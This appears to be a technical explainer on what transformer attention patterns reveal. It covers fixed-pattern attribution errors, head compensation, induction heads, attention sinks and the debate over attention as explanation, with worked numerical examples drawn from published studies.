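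Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many steps from a baseline input to the real one. This would solve the problem of saturation in the two-source example, because the average slope between a score of 0 and a score of ln 999, multiplied by the distance, equals the total change. But in the tests on BERT, its correlation with the effect of removing tokens was −0.05 on SST and 0.00 on IMDB. Arras and colleagues observe that the result depends on the choice of baseline and the number of steps, and that there is usually no ground truth for setting them.

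The evidence from other models is mixed. Achtibat and colleagues report that *AttnLRP* is more faithful than alternative methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. *HiLRP* (2026) compares the two treatments of attention in vision transformers and finds that passing credit through the softmax preserved 0.29 of the total, while holding the weights fixed preserved 0.82. On one of the models, ViT-B, the softmax rule was still better at locating the relevant part of the image. *HiLRP* uses fixed weights by default because they keep more of the total. That is reasonable for decomposing the logit, but preserving the total is little guide to what would happen if the input changed. In the two-source example, fixed weights preserve the total perfectly and still give the query-side feature no effect.

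The direct comparisons therefore give no general answer, but they suggest that fixed weights are a reasonable baseline and that we need specific evidence for a method that sends gradients through the softmax before preferring it. Even the better correlation, 0.52, is too low to rely on for individual tokens.

### What perturbation tests of attribution graphs measure

Attribution graphs make predictions about features instead of tokens, and Ameisen and colleagues tested these predictions by changing features inside the original model. For the graphs of 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and recorded how the features downstream changed. They compared these changes with the influence of one feature on another in the graph, counting all paths between them. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.72. Both quantities were unsigned, so the result indicates that the graphs are fairly good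 at identifying which features affect which, but it does not show whether they get the direction of an effect right.

In a second, more demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model, on which a graph is based, and in the original 18-layer model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. The sizes of the changes diverged much more than their directions, possibly because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation denominators constant.

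These figures are for the whole replacement model, so they include the effects of constant denominators and of the transcoder responding differently from the real MLP layers. We can't use them to estimate the error from fixed patterns, because Ameisen and colleagues also held the patterns fixed in the original model. Their perturbation experiments therefore left out any changes in attention. If the patterns could change, the agreement might be worse, or occasionally better.

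In the two-source example, a graph would have no edge through the head for the query-side feature. Removing that feature from the original model with its attention patterns held fixed would leave the head's output unchanged, so the test would confirm the graph, even though the output would fall by 1 if the patterns could change. Ameisen and colleagues warn that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed" in experiments with frozen patterns. They think the informative part of such a test is whether later effects occur as predicted, for instance when one feature excites a second and the second excites a third.

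Holding attention fixed is useful for testing how well a transcoder imitates the MLP layers, because changes in attention would make the result harder to interpret. But testing a claim about what the model would do without a feature requires an experiment in which attention can change.

### Compensation by later heads

In the examples so far, a single head changed its attention and nothing else in the model reacted. Kamath and colleagues found a wider effect when they steered a group of heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a prompt where the model has to repeat a name. They chose heads that carried much of the relevant edges in the attribution graph, about 3 to 10% of all heads. They scaled down features that helped attract attention to the name, but only on the key side of these heads. When they steered enough heads, the model stopped repeating the name.

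When Kamath and colleagues froze the patterns of all the heads they were not steering, they could steer fewer than half as many heads and get the same effect. They attribute this to heads compensating for each other, which they call the "hydra head" effect. If one head stops attending to the name, a head in a later layer starts attending to it and supplies the missing information. Freezing the other heads' patterns prevents this.

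Suppose removing a feature lowers one head's contribution to the logit from 1 to 0, and a later head's attention shifts in response, adding 0.6. The net change in the logit is −0.4. If we fixed only the later head's pattern, we would measure −1. Fixing patterns can therefore overstate a component's importance, whereas in the earlier examples it hid or understated an effect.

The result comes from a note on one example, and Kamath and colleagues leave a proper study of compensation to later work. It shows that the unsteered heads, on balance, opposed the intervention when their patterns were free to change, but not that they did so by taking over the steered heads' job. One could test this by checking whether particular later heads increase their attention to the name, and whether freezing only those heads makes the steering as effective as freezing all the unsteered heads.

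Compensation also means that a head can contribute to the model's output without the model depending on it. For example, a head may supply a name on a given prompt even though another head would have supplied it if the first were removed. A fixed-pattern analysis is suited to identifying the first head's contribution, but testing whether the model depends on that head requires an experiment in which attention patterns are free to change.

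### Comparing fixed and recomputed patterns

For a particular claim, the error from fixed patterns is not hard to measure. We make the same intervention twice, once with the patterns fixed and once with the model free to recompute them:

1. Run the model normally, and record its attention patterns and the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two logits.
2. Make the intervention, with every head using its recorded pattern, and measure the quantity again.
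3. Make the same intervention, let every head compute its pattern from the changed inputs, and measure the quantity once more.
4. Compare the changes from step 1 to step 2 and from step 1 to step 3. The gap between them is the effect of the changes in attention.

The two interventions have to be otherwise identical, with the MLP layers and the normalisation either responding normally in both or fixed in both. If a researcher compares a prediction from an attribution graph with a free run of the model, the gap will also include the transcoder's errors, and we cannot tell how much of it is due to attention.

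For the feature that supplies both the value and the score of source 1, the change is −1.5 with fixed patterns and −2 with recomputed ones. It can be useful to add a run that keeps the inputs unchanged but uses the patterns from step 3. Here it gives −1, the effect of moving attention while the values stay fixed. The two separate effects, −1.5 and −1, add up to −2.5 rather than −2, for the same reason as when patching keys and values. There is no unique way to divide the overlap of 0.5 between the two paths, so it is better to report all three numbers.

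The acceptable gap depends on the claim. If the claim is that a feature accounts for most of a logit, a fall of 1.5 instead of 2 hardly affects the conclusion. But if the claim is that a word doesn't matter because its edges in the graph are small, the same gap of 0.5 could refute it. A gap near zero can also mislead, since the effects of several heads may cancel. It helps to check how much the patterns changed, then fix them one layer or one head at a time to find where the gap arises.

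The size of the intervention matters because of saturation. In the example with a score of ln 999, lowering the score by 1 changes the output by only about −0.007, so fixed and recomputed patterns would seem to agree. Removing the score changes the output by about −2. An experiment with a small change therefore doesn't support a claim about removal, and we should test a change as large as the one the claim describes.

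Each comparison takes three runs of the model, or four with the extra one. This is practical for the few mechanisms that a researcher wants to report, but it would take far too much compute for every feature in a graph. A fast estimate that recomputes attention weights, like that of Kramár and colleagues, can help researchers choose what to test. They should include some inputs with small edges in the fixed-pattern graph, especially features at the query position, because the graph is most likely to miss their effects.

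## Why are attention patterns often readable in small models?

The error from fixing an attention pattern matters less when we can explain why the head attends where it does, as we often can in the smallest models. Elhage and colleagues used short rules, such as "attends to the previous token", to describe many heads in their one- and two-layer attention-only models. This was possible partly because the models have few components and partly because most of the heads turned out to have simple functions.

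### Scores from a table

In a one-layer model, the heads read the residual stream before any other component has written to it. The vector at each position is only the embedding of the token there. If we leave position aside for now, the score between query position i and source position j is

s_ij = t_i^T (W_E^T W_QK W_E) t_j.

The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, and t_i and t_j pick out a single entry. The attention score from "at" to "keep" is therefore the same in every text. In a deeper model, the vector at "keep" may also contain information about the rest of the sentence, so the two tokens alone no longer determine the score.

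The head's output is just as simple to interpret, because no MLP layer or later head processes it. The expanded OV table therefore gives the whole effect of attending to a token.

The two tables share the source token, so together they describe triples that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram has the form [source] … [destination][out], where the destination is the current token and the source occurs anywhere before it. The QK table gives the score between destination and source, and the OV table gives the resulting change in the logit of the third token. One example is "Israel … K", which raises the logit of "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament.

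Other skip-trigrams reflect how the tokenizer splits text. The name "Ralph" is usually one token, which includes the space before it. At the start of a paragraph there is no space, so the tokenizer splits the name into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

### Copying heads

Most of the large entries that Elhage and colleagues found involve copying. Attending to a token raises that token's own logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. The QK circuit restricts this to places where the token could plausibly come next. For instance, the characters that introduce a LaTeX command attend to an earlier "lambda", and the head then raises the logit of "lambda".

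Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to count copying heads without reading billions of table entries. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M, with eigenvalue λ, if Mv = λv. When M is the OV table, v is a weighted combination of tokens, and a positive λ means that attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. For example, the combination might be a group of plural words that raise each other's logits. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones, so a matrix with mostly positive eigenvalues is unlikely to arise by chance. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with what they saw when they inspected the tables.

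Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but don't prove it. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens with this OV table:

| | Attend to token 1 | Attend to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of token 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Change in logit of token 2 | 2 | −1 |

The diagonal entries are 4 and −1, and the eigenvalues are 1 and 2. Both eigenvalues are positive, yet attending to token 2 lowers its own logit. Because the eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, positive eigenvalues show only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues also looked at the diagonal directly, and at how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. These measures gave similar results, but Elhage and colleagues considered none of them a fully reliable definition of copying. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense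 from nearby words, which is copying in some sense, though no single token is repeated.

### Heads that attend by position

A few heads in the one-layer models attend mainly by distance. To see how, we can put the position vectors back into the score. In these models they enter only the queries and keys, so the score is

(x_i + p_i)^T W_QK (x_j + p_j),

where p_i is the vector for position i. Multiplying this out gives four terms. One depends only on the two tokens, one only on the two positions, and the other two on a token and a position. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) also separates token and position parts in a one-layer, one-head model. There the position vectors enter the stream, so the OV circuit has a position part as well.

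In a positional head, the term with the two positions dominates. The position vectors of Elhage and colleagues consist of pairs (cos ωi, sin ωi) for many frequencies ω, and moving one position along the text rotates each pair by the angle ω. If W_QK turns every pair in p_j forward by one position, the term becomes a sum of cosines,

Σ_ω cos(ω(i − j − 1)).

Every cosine equals 1 when j is the position just before i. At other distances the cosines differ and partly cancel, so the previous token gets the highest score. One example head attends to either the current or the previous token.

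A purely positional attention pattern is the easiest kind to read. It looks the same on any text of the same length, so removing a feature or changing a word leaves it almost unchanged, and holding it fixed introduces little error.

### Where the tables mislead

The tables together have 60 billion entries in a one-layer model with 12 heads. Apart from their size, three problems make individual entries hard to read.

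The first problem comes from comparing scores between different query tokens. To find skip-trigrams, Elhage and colleagues fixed a source token and listed the destination tokens with the largest QK entries. But a large score produces a large attention weight only if it exceeds the other scores in its row. Suppose the source token "keep" is one of ten tokens in a text. If the destination token "in" gives all ten a score of 8, "keep" gets a weight of 0.1. If the destination token "at" gives "keep" a score of 3 and the others 0, "keep" gets a weight of about 0.69. Ranking by score would put "in" above "at", even though "at" attends more to "keep".

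Skip-trigrams also compete for attention. Suppose "K" gives "Israel" a score of 6 and eight other tokens a score of 0, so the attention weight on "Israel" is 0.98. Adding a token with a score of 9 reduces that weight to about 0.05. If the added token has no effect on any logit, it nearly removes the skip-trigram's effect, although neither table entry for "Israel" has changed. Predicting a skip-trigram's effect on a text therefore requires checking the scores of the other tokens there. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the pattern depends on all the source tokens, but the list of skip-trigrams doesn't show this.

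The third problem is a limit of the model itself, and it causes the errors with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A head represents the effect of three tokens a, b and c as a product, f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c), where a is the source, b the destination and c the predicted token. Suppose "in" attends to "keep" with weight 0.5 and "at" attends to it with weight 0.4, and full attention to "keep" would raise "mind" by 2 and "bay" by 3. After "in", the head adds 1.0 to "mind" and 1.5 to "bay". After "at", it adds 0.8 and 1.2. It raises "bay" more in both cases, and no choice of weights could make it raise "mind" more after "in" and "bay" more after "at".

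The model can still get the phrases right in other ways. The direct path can raise "mind" after "in", or two heads can each handle one phrase, one attending from "in" and the other from "at". Elhage and colleagues think that such errors are probably a good trade-off for the model overall. They often saw these errors but did not measure how much they raise the loss. The errors look arbitrary from the model's outputs alone, but the tables explain them, which is a success for the method.

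### Two layers and the induction head

A one-layer model can repeat a name only where the token associations it has learned make the name plausible. It may learn that "Dursley" often follows "Mrs", but this doesn't help with a name it has rarely seen. Two-layer models develop a more general method using induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it.

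If each word in "then Mrs Dursley told Mrs" is one token, the model at position 5 (the second "Mrs") has to predict the next token.

1. A head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it, and adds information about the token there to the stream. Position 3 now contains the embedding of "Dursley" and a transformed copy of "Mrs".
2. A second-layer head, the induction head, computes its query at position 5 from the current token, "Mrs".
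3. It computes its keys from the updated stream, so the key at position 3 depends partly on the copied "Mrs". This is K-composition. The copy matches the query, and position 3 gets a high score.
4. The induction head therefore attends to "Dursley", and its OV circuit copies the token it attends to. The logit of "Dursley" rises.

In symbols, if the first-layer head attends entirely to the previous token, the vector at position j becomes x_j + W_OV1 x_{j−1}. The score then gains the term

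x_i^T W_QK W_OV1 x_{j−1},

which compares the current token with the token just before the source. The head needs W_QK W_OV1 to give high scores to pairs of identical tokens. With the copying OV circuit, the head then needs no stored knowledge of which token tends to follow which.

A single layer cannot do this, because its attention scores depend only on the tokens and positions of the query and source, and "Dursley" by itself contains no information about the word before it. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) makes the same point and obtains the mechanism in a two-layer model with one head per layer. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), the two types of head emerged together, just as the loss dropped. Averaged over nine heads per layer and 32 sequences, first-layer attention was concentrated on the previous token, and second-layer attention on the token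 after the match.

The score can be even simpler. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a stripped-down attention-only model on sequences in which each item is drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the previous item. Two parameters dominated its training. One sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous item, and the other, β, sets how sharply the second layer responds to a match. The second-layer score is β times the share of the source position's first-layer attention that falls on items identical to the current one.

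If β is 5 and the first layer attends only to the previous token, position 3 in our text gets a score of 5 and the other four positions get 0. The weight on "Dursley" is then about 0.97. If only half of the first layer's attention went to the previous token and the rest went to tokens that don't match, the score would be 2.5 and the weight about 0.75.

### Testing the mechanism

An attention pattern on one familiar paragraph could have many explanations. A copying head might attend to "Dursley" because names often follow "Mrs", not because it matched the current "Mrs" to an earlier one. Elhage and colleagues therefore gave their model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Such text is unlike anything in training, and ordinary statistics about which token follows which don't help to predict it. The heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token earlier in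 the sequence.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this test to define induction heads. On repeated random tokens, an induction head attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, and raises the logit of the token it attends to. Because this definition specifies a head's behaviour and not its mechanism, it can also apply to large models, where heads may also match tokens that are merely similar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism is more complex in large models.

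The weights of the two-layer model also provide evidence for this mechanism. It requires the matching matrix and the OV matrix both to map tokens to themselves, and both had strongly positive eigenvalues in all the induction heads. Elhage and colleagues had selected these heads for their strong K-composition, but this does not make the argument circular, because strong composition could just as well have had negative eigenvalues and the selection did not favour OV matrices that copy.

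Olsson and colleagues tested the role of the shifted keys by letting each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it, in a proportion learned during training. They then measured in-context learning, meaning how much better a model predicts late tokens in a text than early ones. Ordinary one-layer models never get very good at this, but one-layer models with mixed keys did, and deeper models with mixed keys improved earlier in training than usual. This supports the claim that one-layer models lack only the information about the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time and found that nearly all the in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads.

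The rule can also make predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows the first two occurrences of "Mrs", but "Potter" follows the third. When induction heads formed during training, the model became worse at predicting "Potter" there, as one would expect from heads that repeat what came before.

### Readable and explained

An induction head's pattern is easy to read. In the example, the last row has a weight of 0.97 on "Dursley", and we can correctly say that the head attended to this token and predicted it would occur again. Elhage and colleagues could explain the model's behaviour on a fair number of tokens this way.

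The same row gives the first "Mrs" a weight of less than 0.01, although the prediction depends on it. If we change that word to "Mr", no position matches, all five scores are equal, and the weight on "Dursley" drops from 0.97 to 0.2. With the pattern fixed, the weight would stay at 0.97, and the first "Mrs" would get almost no credit unless the induction head also moved the copy of it as part of a value. Gradients through the softmax also give it little credit, as Elhage and colleagues point out, because the softmax is saturated when a head puts nearly all its weight on one position.

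We call a pattern readable if a short rule predicts where the head attends, and explained if we can trace its scores back to the inputs and weights that produce them. In a one-layer model, we can get both the rule and its cause from the QK table and the position vectors. In a two-layer model, the rule "attends to the token after the last match" describes an induction head's pattern but leaves out the previous-token head that its scores depend on. The previous-token head's own pattern shows that it moves information one step along, but not that its main use is to direct the induction head's attention. Elhage and colleagues call the patterns of induction heads both very informative and misleading.

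An error in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* shows how much of an attention pattern's cause can go unnoticed. The paper measured composition between two heads by multiplying their relevant weight matrices and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the matrices. The first version of its diagram showed significant K-composition between the induction heads and one first-layer head, and no significant Q- or V-composition. But the software had cyclically reordered the matrices to save time, which preserves the product's eigenvalues but can change its size. As a result, the diagram mostly measured how much an induction head's query reads from the directions the previous-token head writes to, a quantity that picks out induction and filters out other composition.

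The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. With information from further back, an induction head could match a longer stretch of text, such as two tokens in a row. Elhage and colleagues had described the previous-token mechanism as the minimal one and had seen more complex versions in other models. In this model, they had assumed the minimal version was the whole mechanism, and looking at the attention patterns had not corrected that assumption.

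Two different algorithms can produce the same readable pattern. Gibson and colleagues trained full two-layer transformers, with MLP layers, on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. With more than about 94 processes, the models developed induction heads. With fewer, they learned to recognise which process had produced the sequence and recalled its statistics from their weights. In its mature form, this second algorithm also starts with a first layer that attends to the previous item. The second layer then spreads its attention over the whole sequence and averages the values. When Gibson and colleagues replaced this average with one from another process, the model made predictions for that other process. We therefore can't identify the algorithm from the first-layer pattern. The second-layer pattern shows only that the head averages, and the information the predictions depend on is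 in the values.

### Small models with unreadable patterns

Small size does not guarantee readable patterns. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets of several types. To predict which closing bracket may come next, a model has to track the last unmatched opening bracket. The obvious solution is to attend to that bracket, and earlier researchers had reported patterns of this kind. But most of the trained models did not attend this way, including models with at least 97% accuracy.

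Their proof starts from the fact that a matched pair of brackets should have no effect on later predictions, so the contributions of the two brackets must cancel. They cancel at every query only if the difference between the two brackets' attention scores is the same whichever closing bracket the model is at. Many patterns meet this condition, including equal attention to every token. With equal attention, matched pairs cancel in the average, and the result depends only on the unmatched brackets. In the trained models, patterns closer to meeting the condition were associated with better generalisation, so an unreadable pattern did not indicate a poor solution.

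These models have a feed-forward network after the attention layer, which can compute the answer from an average over many positions. In the attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues, the last head's output instead goes directly to the logits through a fixed linear map. To copy one particular token, such a head has to put most of its attention on that token, so its pattern shows which token it copies.

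## Why do attention patterns explain less in larger models?

In a one-layer attention-only model, we can usually infer from a large attention weight which token the head matched and where most of its output came from. Both inferences become less reliable in larger models. A head may attend mostly to one position but move almost nothing from it, and the vector at that position may contain information that earlier layers moved there from other tokens.

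### Weight and effect

A source contributes its attention weight multiplied by the vector that the head moves from it. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 therefore contributes more (length 0.5) than a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 (length 0.09). For this reason, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of the product, A_ij W_OV x_j, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. Elhage and colleagues plot nearly the same quantity, but use the length of the value vector before W_O is applied. They call the result a value-weighted attention pattern.

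The two kinds of pattern can look very different. BERT's input has a separator token at the end of each passage. Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that many heads give this token a large weight, although changing the weight hardly affects the model's predictions. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to move. Kobayashi and colleagues examined BERT's 144 heads on 992 extracts from Wikipedia and found that separators contributed little despite their large weights. Larger weights on separators tended to go with shorter transformed vectors, which largely cancelled the effect of the weights. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

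They found a similar effect for common words. Heads moved longer vectors from rarer words (a rank correlation of 0.75), but a word's average attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06). BERT thus reduces the influence of common words through the values, and a plot of the weights doesn't show this.

Length is still a crude measure because it ignores direction. The values of 2 and −2 in our two-source example have the same size but opposite effects, and a head can move a long vector in a direction that no later component reads. To explain a logit or feature, we should use the contribution to it, which a fixed-pattern analysis already calculates. The gap between attention weight and effect is therefore a problem when reading attention plots, but it doesn't affect fixed-pattern calculations.

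### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a position, often the first token, that receives much attention while little information is moved from it. For example, Elhage and colleagues found that when the current token has not occurred earlier, induction heads attend to a special token at the start of the text, whose value vector is small. A common explanation, described in the 2026 survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, is that the attention weights in each row must sum to 1, so a head has to attend somewhere even when no key is relevant.

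A value-weighted pattern can also mislead because it hides the sink. Suppose we add a third source to our example, with a value of 0 and a score of ln 12. The exponentiated scores are now 3, 1 and 12, so the weights are 0.1875, 0.0625 and 0.75, and the head adds only 0.25 to the logit instead of 1. The sink adds nothing to the logit directly, but its score affects how much the other sources add. If that score fell to 0, the head would add 0.8, but if we held the weights fixed, we would predict no change.

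Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out how the attention sink arises in the smallest version of GPT-2. They found that in 40-token texts, the first position received 56% of the attention from the second half of the text, averaged over the heads of layers 4 to 11.

The explanation involves the bias terms that we have so far left out. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector b to each query, so the score becomes

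(W_Q x_i + b) · k_j = (W_Q x_i) · k_j + b · k_j.

The last term does not depend on the query position, so it raises or lowers the score of source j for every query alike. For the first position it is unusually large. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, and the first MLP layer turns the one for position 1 into a signal with a few extremely large entries. The key matrices of later heads map this signal onto nearly the same direction as b. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part by changing it and measuring the average weight on the first position again:

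| Change to the model | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Remove the key weights that read the three largest entries | 0.367 |
| Remove the key weights for three random entries | 0.563 |

So the sink depends on the position, not the word there. Swapping the MLP's outputs between positions 1 and 2 also removed nearly all the attention to position 1, while swapping the original position vectors had almost no effect.

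This is good evidence about GPT-2, but it doesn't generalise far. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that models without query biases also have sinks, as do models without explicit position vectors, so other architectures must produce them differently. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, propose a more general cause. The first position can attend only to itself, while later positions average several values, which reduces variance. They argue that certain MLP neurons then amplify this difference until the first token's vector stands out. They could create a sink at any position by changing the attention mask or raising the variance of a chosen token. The role of very large activations is still disputed, since *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) cites work in which changes to normalisation suppressed these activations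 but the sinks remained.

Sinks may also be useful. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) relays a suggestion by Barbero and colleagues that sinks slow the mixing of information between positions, which could otherwise make the vectors too similar. Some sinks may also contain information. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes recent work on models that process images and text, which reports that the sink contains global information that affects the output. A start token in a causal model cannot contain information about later text, because it never attends to it, but a sink on an image patch could contain information about earlier patches.

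### The dispute over attention as explanation

Well before researchers began tracing circuits in transformers, they argued about what attention weights explain. The main papers date from 2019 and mostly concern an older design. In that design, a recurrent network reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word, a single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer classifies the text. Many papers showed the weights as a heat map over the words and treated the highlighted words as the reason for the prediction.

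In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) first tested whether attention weights agree with other measures of a word's importance. On sentences from film reviews, the weights had an average rank correlation of about 0.4 with gradients and about 0.33 with the effect of leaving a word out. Both correlations were lower on some other datasets. They calculated the gradients with the attention weights held constant, so the first correlation compares a word's weight with its influence through the value path. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to 0.69.

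Their second test kept the word vectors and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for the most different set of weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and often found one that highlighted entirely different words. For one negative review, the model gave the same output whether the weights highlighted "waste", as they did originally, or "was". Detecting diabetes from hospital records was an exception. Changing the weights did alter positive predictions there, probably because a few words are decisive.

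In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked the narrower question of whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer, whatever those inputs mean. They set chosen weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the highest-weighted sentence usually had a larger effect than removing a random one, but it changed the predicted class in only 9 to 14% of texts.

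They then removed items in order of importance until the class changed. Ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight often required fewer removals than ranking by the weights themselves, and ranking by the product of weight and gradient often required slightly fewer still. We would expect this because the gradient with respect to a weight reflects the value at that source, so multiplying it by the weight gives a quantity that corresponds to the source's contribution.

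Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations that Jain and Wallace reported but disputed the second test. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of a second explanation does not make the first one false. They ran several experiments of their own:

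- They trained models with equal weights on all words. On two news datasets these did practically as well as models with learned attention, so those datasets can't tell us whether learned attention is informative.
- They trained a single model to match the original predictions while attending elsewhere. This worked on several datasets, although the weights could not differ as much as when Jain and Wallace chose them text by text.
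- They gave fixed attention weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On IMDB film reviews, it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the recurrent model's weights, and 0.700 with weights from the model trained to attend elsewhere.

The last experiment shows that the learned weights contain information about which words matter, since a different model could use them, though on one medical dataset the alternative weights worked equally well. But Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their adversarial models should make anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention cautious. In a 2026 retrospective, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng credit the dispute with moving the field from plotting attention to intervening on heads.

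The dispute was mostly about whether an attention weight measures a word's importance and whether different weights could give the same prediction. An analysis that holds attention patterns fixed doesn't have to assume that the weights measure importance or that only those weights would give the prediction. When all the values are equal, the weights don't affect the output, so different patterns should give nearly the same output wherever the values are similar.

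Serrano and Smith found evidence that a recurrent network makes the word vectors similar to one another. Their models with a recurrent network kept their original decision until a surprisingly large share of the vectors had been removed. The decision changed much sooner when each vector could draw only on nearby words, and sooner still when it depended on its own word alone. The recurrent network apparently spreads the relevant information over many positions, so the attention weight on one position no longer corresponds to one word.

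### What a position contains in later layers

The earlier layers of a transformer have a similar effect. We label each row and column of an attention pattern with a token, but a later head computes its scores from vectors in which that token may be only a minor part.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed examples. It presents an interactive tool from Anthropic that displays a head's attention over many texts and relates it to features. The paper uses the tool to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and one of them, in the middle layers, shows the problem especially well.

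The tokens involved in this head's strongest attention were mostly places, with some people and sports teams. The head seemed to attend to the item that does not belong, rather than the one most obviously related. For example, it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for. In test sentences that Luger and colleagues then wrote, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić had played for Real Madrid.

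To test this, they generated 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in one country when one of them is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's weights may explain this. After the averages were subtracted, the query for a country had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about 0 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have a slightly positive similarity (0.17), so the query and key matrices reverse its sign.

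Even with this rule, many ordinary examples remained hard to interpret. In one text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The word "a" doesn't itself explain this. When Luger and colleagues traced the score to pairs of features, the strongest pair was a feature for Ivory Coast at the query and a Zambian feature at "a".

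The Zambian feature came from the name Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity mentioned in the text. An earlier head attends from "a" to that name and writes Zambian features at "a". The later head reads them through its keys, which is K-composition, as in an induction head. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10. If we had held the original pattern fixed, we would have predicted a weight of 0.87 in every case.

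The replacements support the rule, but the rule doesn't explain the whole weight. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27, well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so something else about "Ivory Coast" must raise the score. The replacements change only the query, so removing the earlier head's output at "a" would test more directly whether the Zambian features matter.

A head that reads imported information can still be easy to explain. Another of the four heads extends induction to rhyme. At the end of a line of verse, it attends from the second token of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". This cannot be ordinary induction, because "gleam" has not occurred before. A line break has no sound of its own, but this one's position carries a feature for a line break that follows an "ee" sound, which matches a query feature for a similar sound at the end of a line. The OV circuit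 then copies the line break, as in ordinary induction. Luger and colleagues could trace this case from end to end because a clear pair of features explained the match and the head then only copied. They consider their rule for the head that attends to the odd item out only part of what that head does, even with places.

Luger and colleagues found token-level patterns typically less readable in the middle layers than in the early ones. This compares layers within one model, so it suggests that depth makes patterns harder to read but leaves open whether model size does too. We also can't infer from the four heads how common each kind is, because they weren't a random sample. Luger and colleagues chose some because they were extreme on a metric or because earlier studies had described them.

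### Several functions in one head

A head may have more than one function, even where every token-level pattern is readable. Earlier work had identified an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps compute the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues looked at its strongest examples across many texts and found two further uses. The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also does this within long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", for instance.

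Such a head is polysemantic, meaning it performs several unrelated functions on different inputs. As evidence of this, Luger and colleagues projected the head's queries, keys and outputs onto the few directions of greatest variation, and its three functions formed separate clusters in each. They treat this as a hint rather than proof, because those directions may not be the ones that affect the scores.

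We can also know that a head handles years without knowing its rule. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the features in individual examples had revealed this limit.

A narrow test can make a head's function seem more specific than it is. Earlier researchers had found another head while studying how the model picks answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. Its queries, keys and outputs did not form clusters but one continuous cloud. In every example that Luger and colleagues examined, the OV circuit copied the content at the attended position. The QK circuit matched a position that the model had marked as relevant with one where it was about to produce that content.

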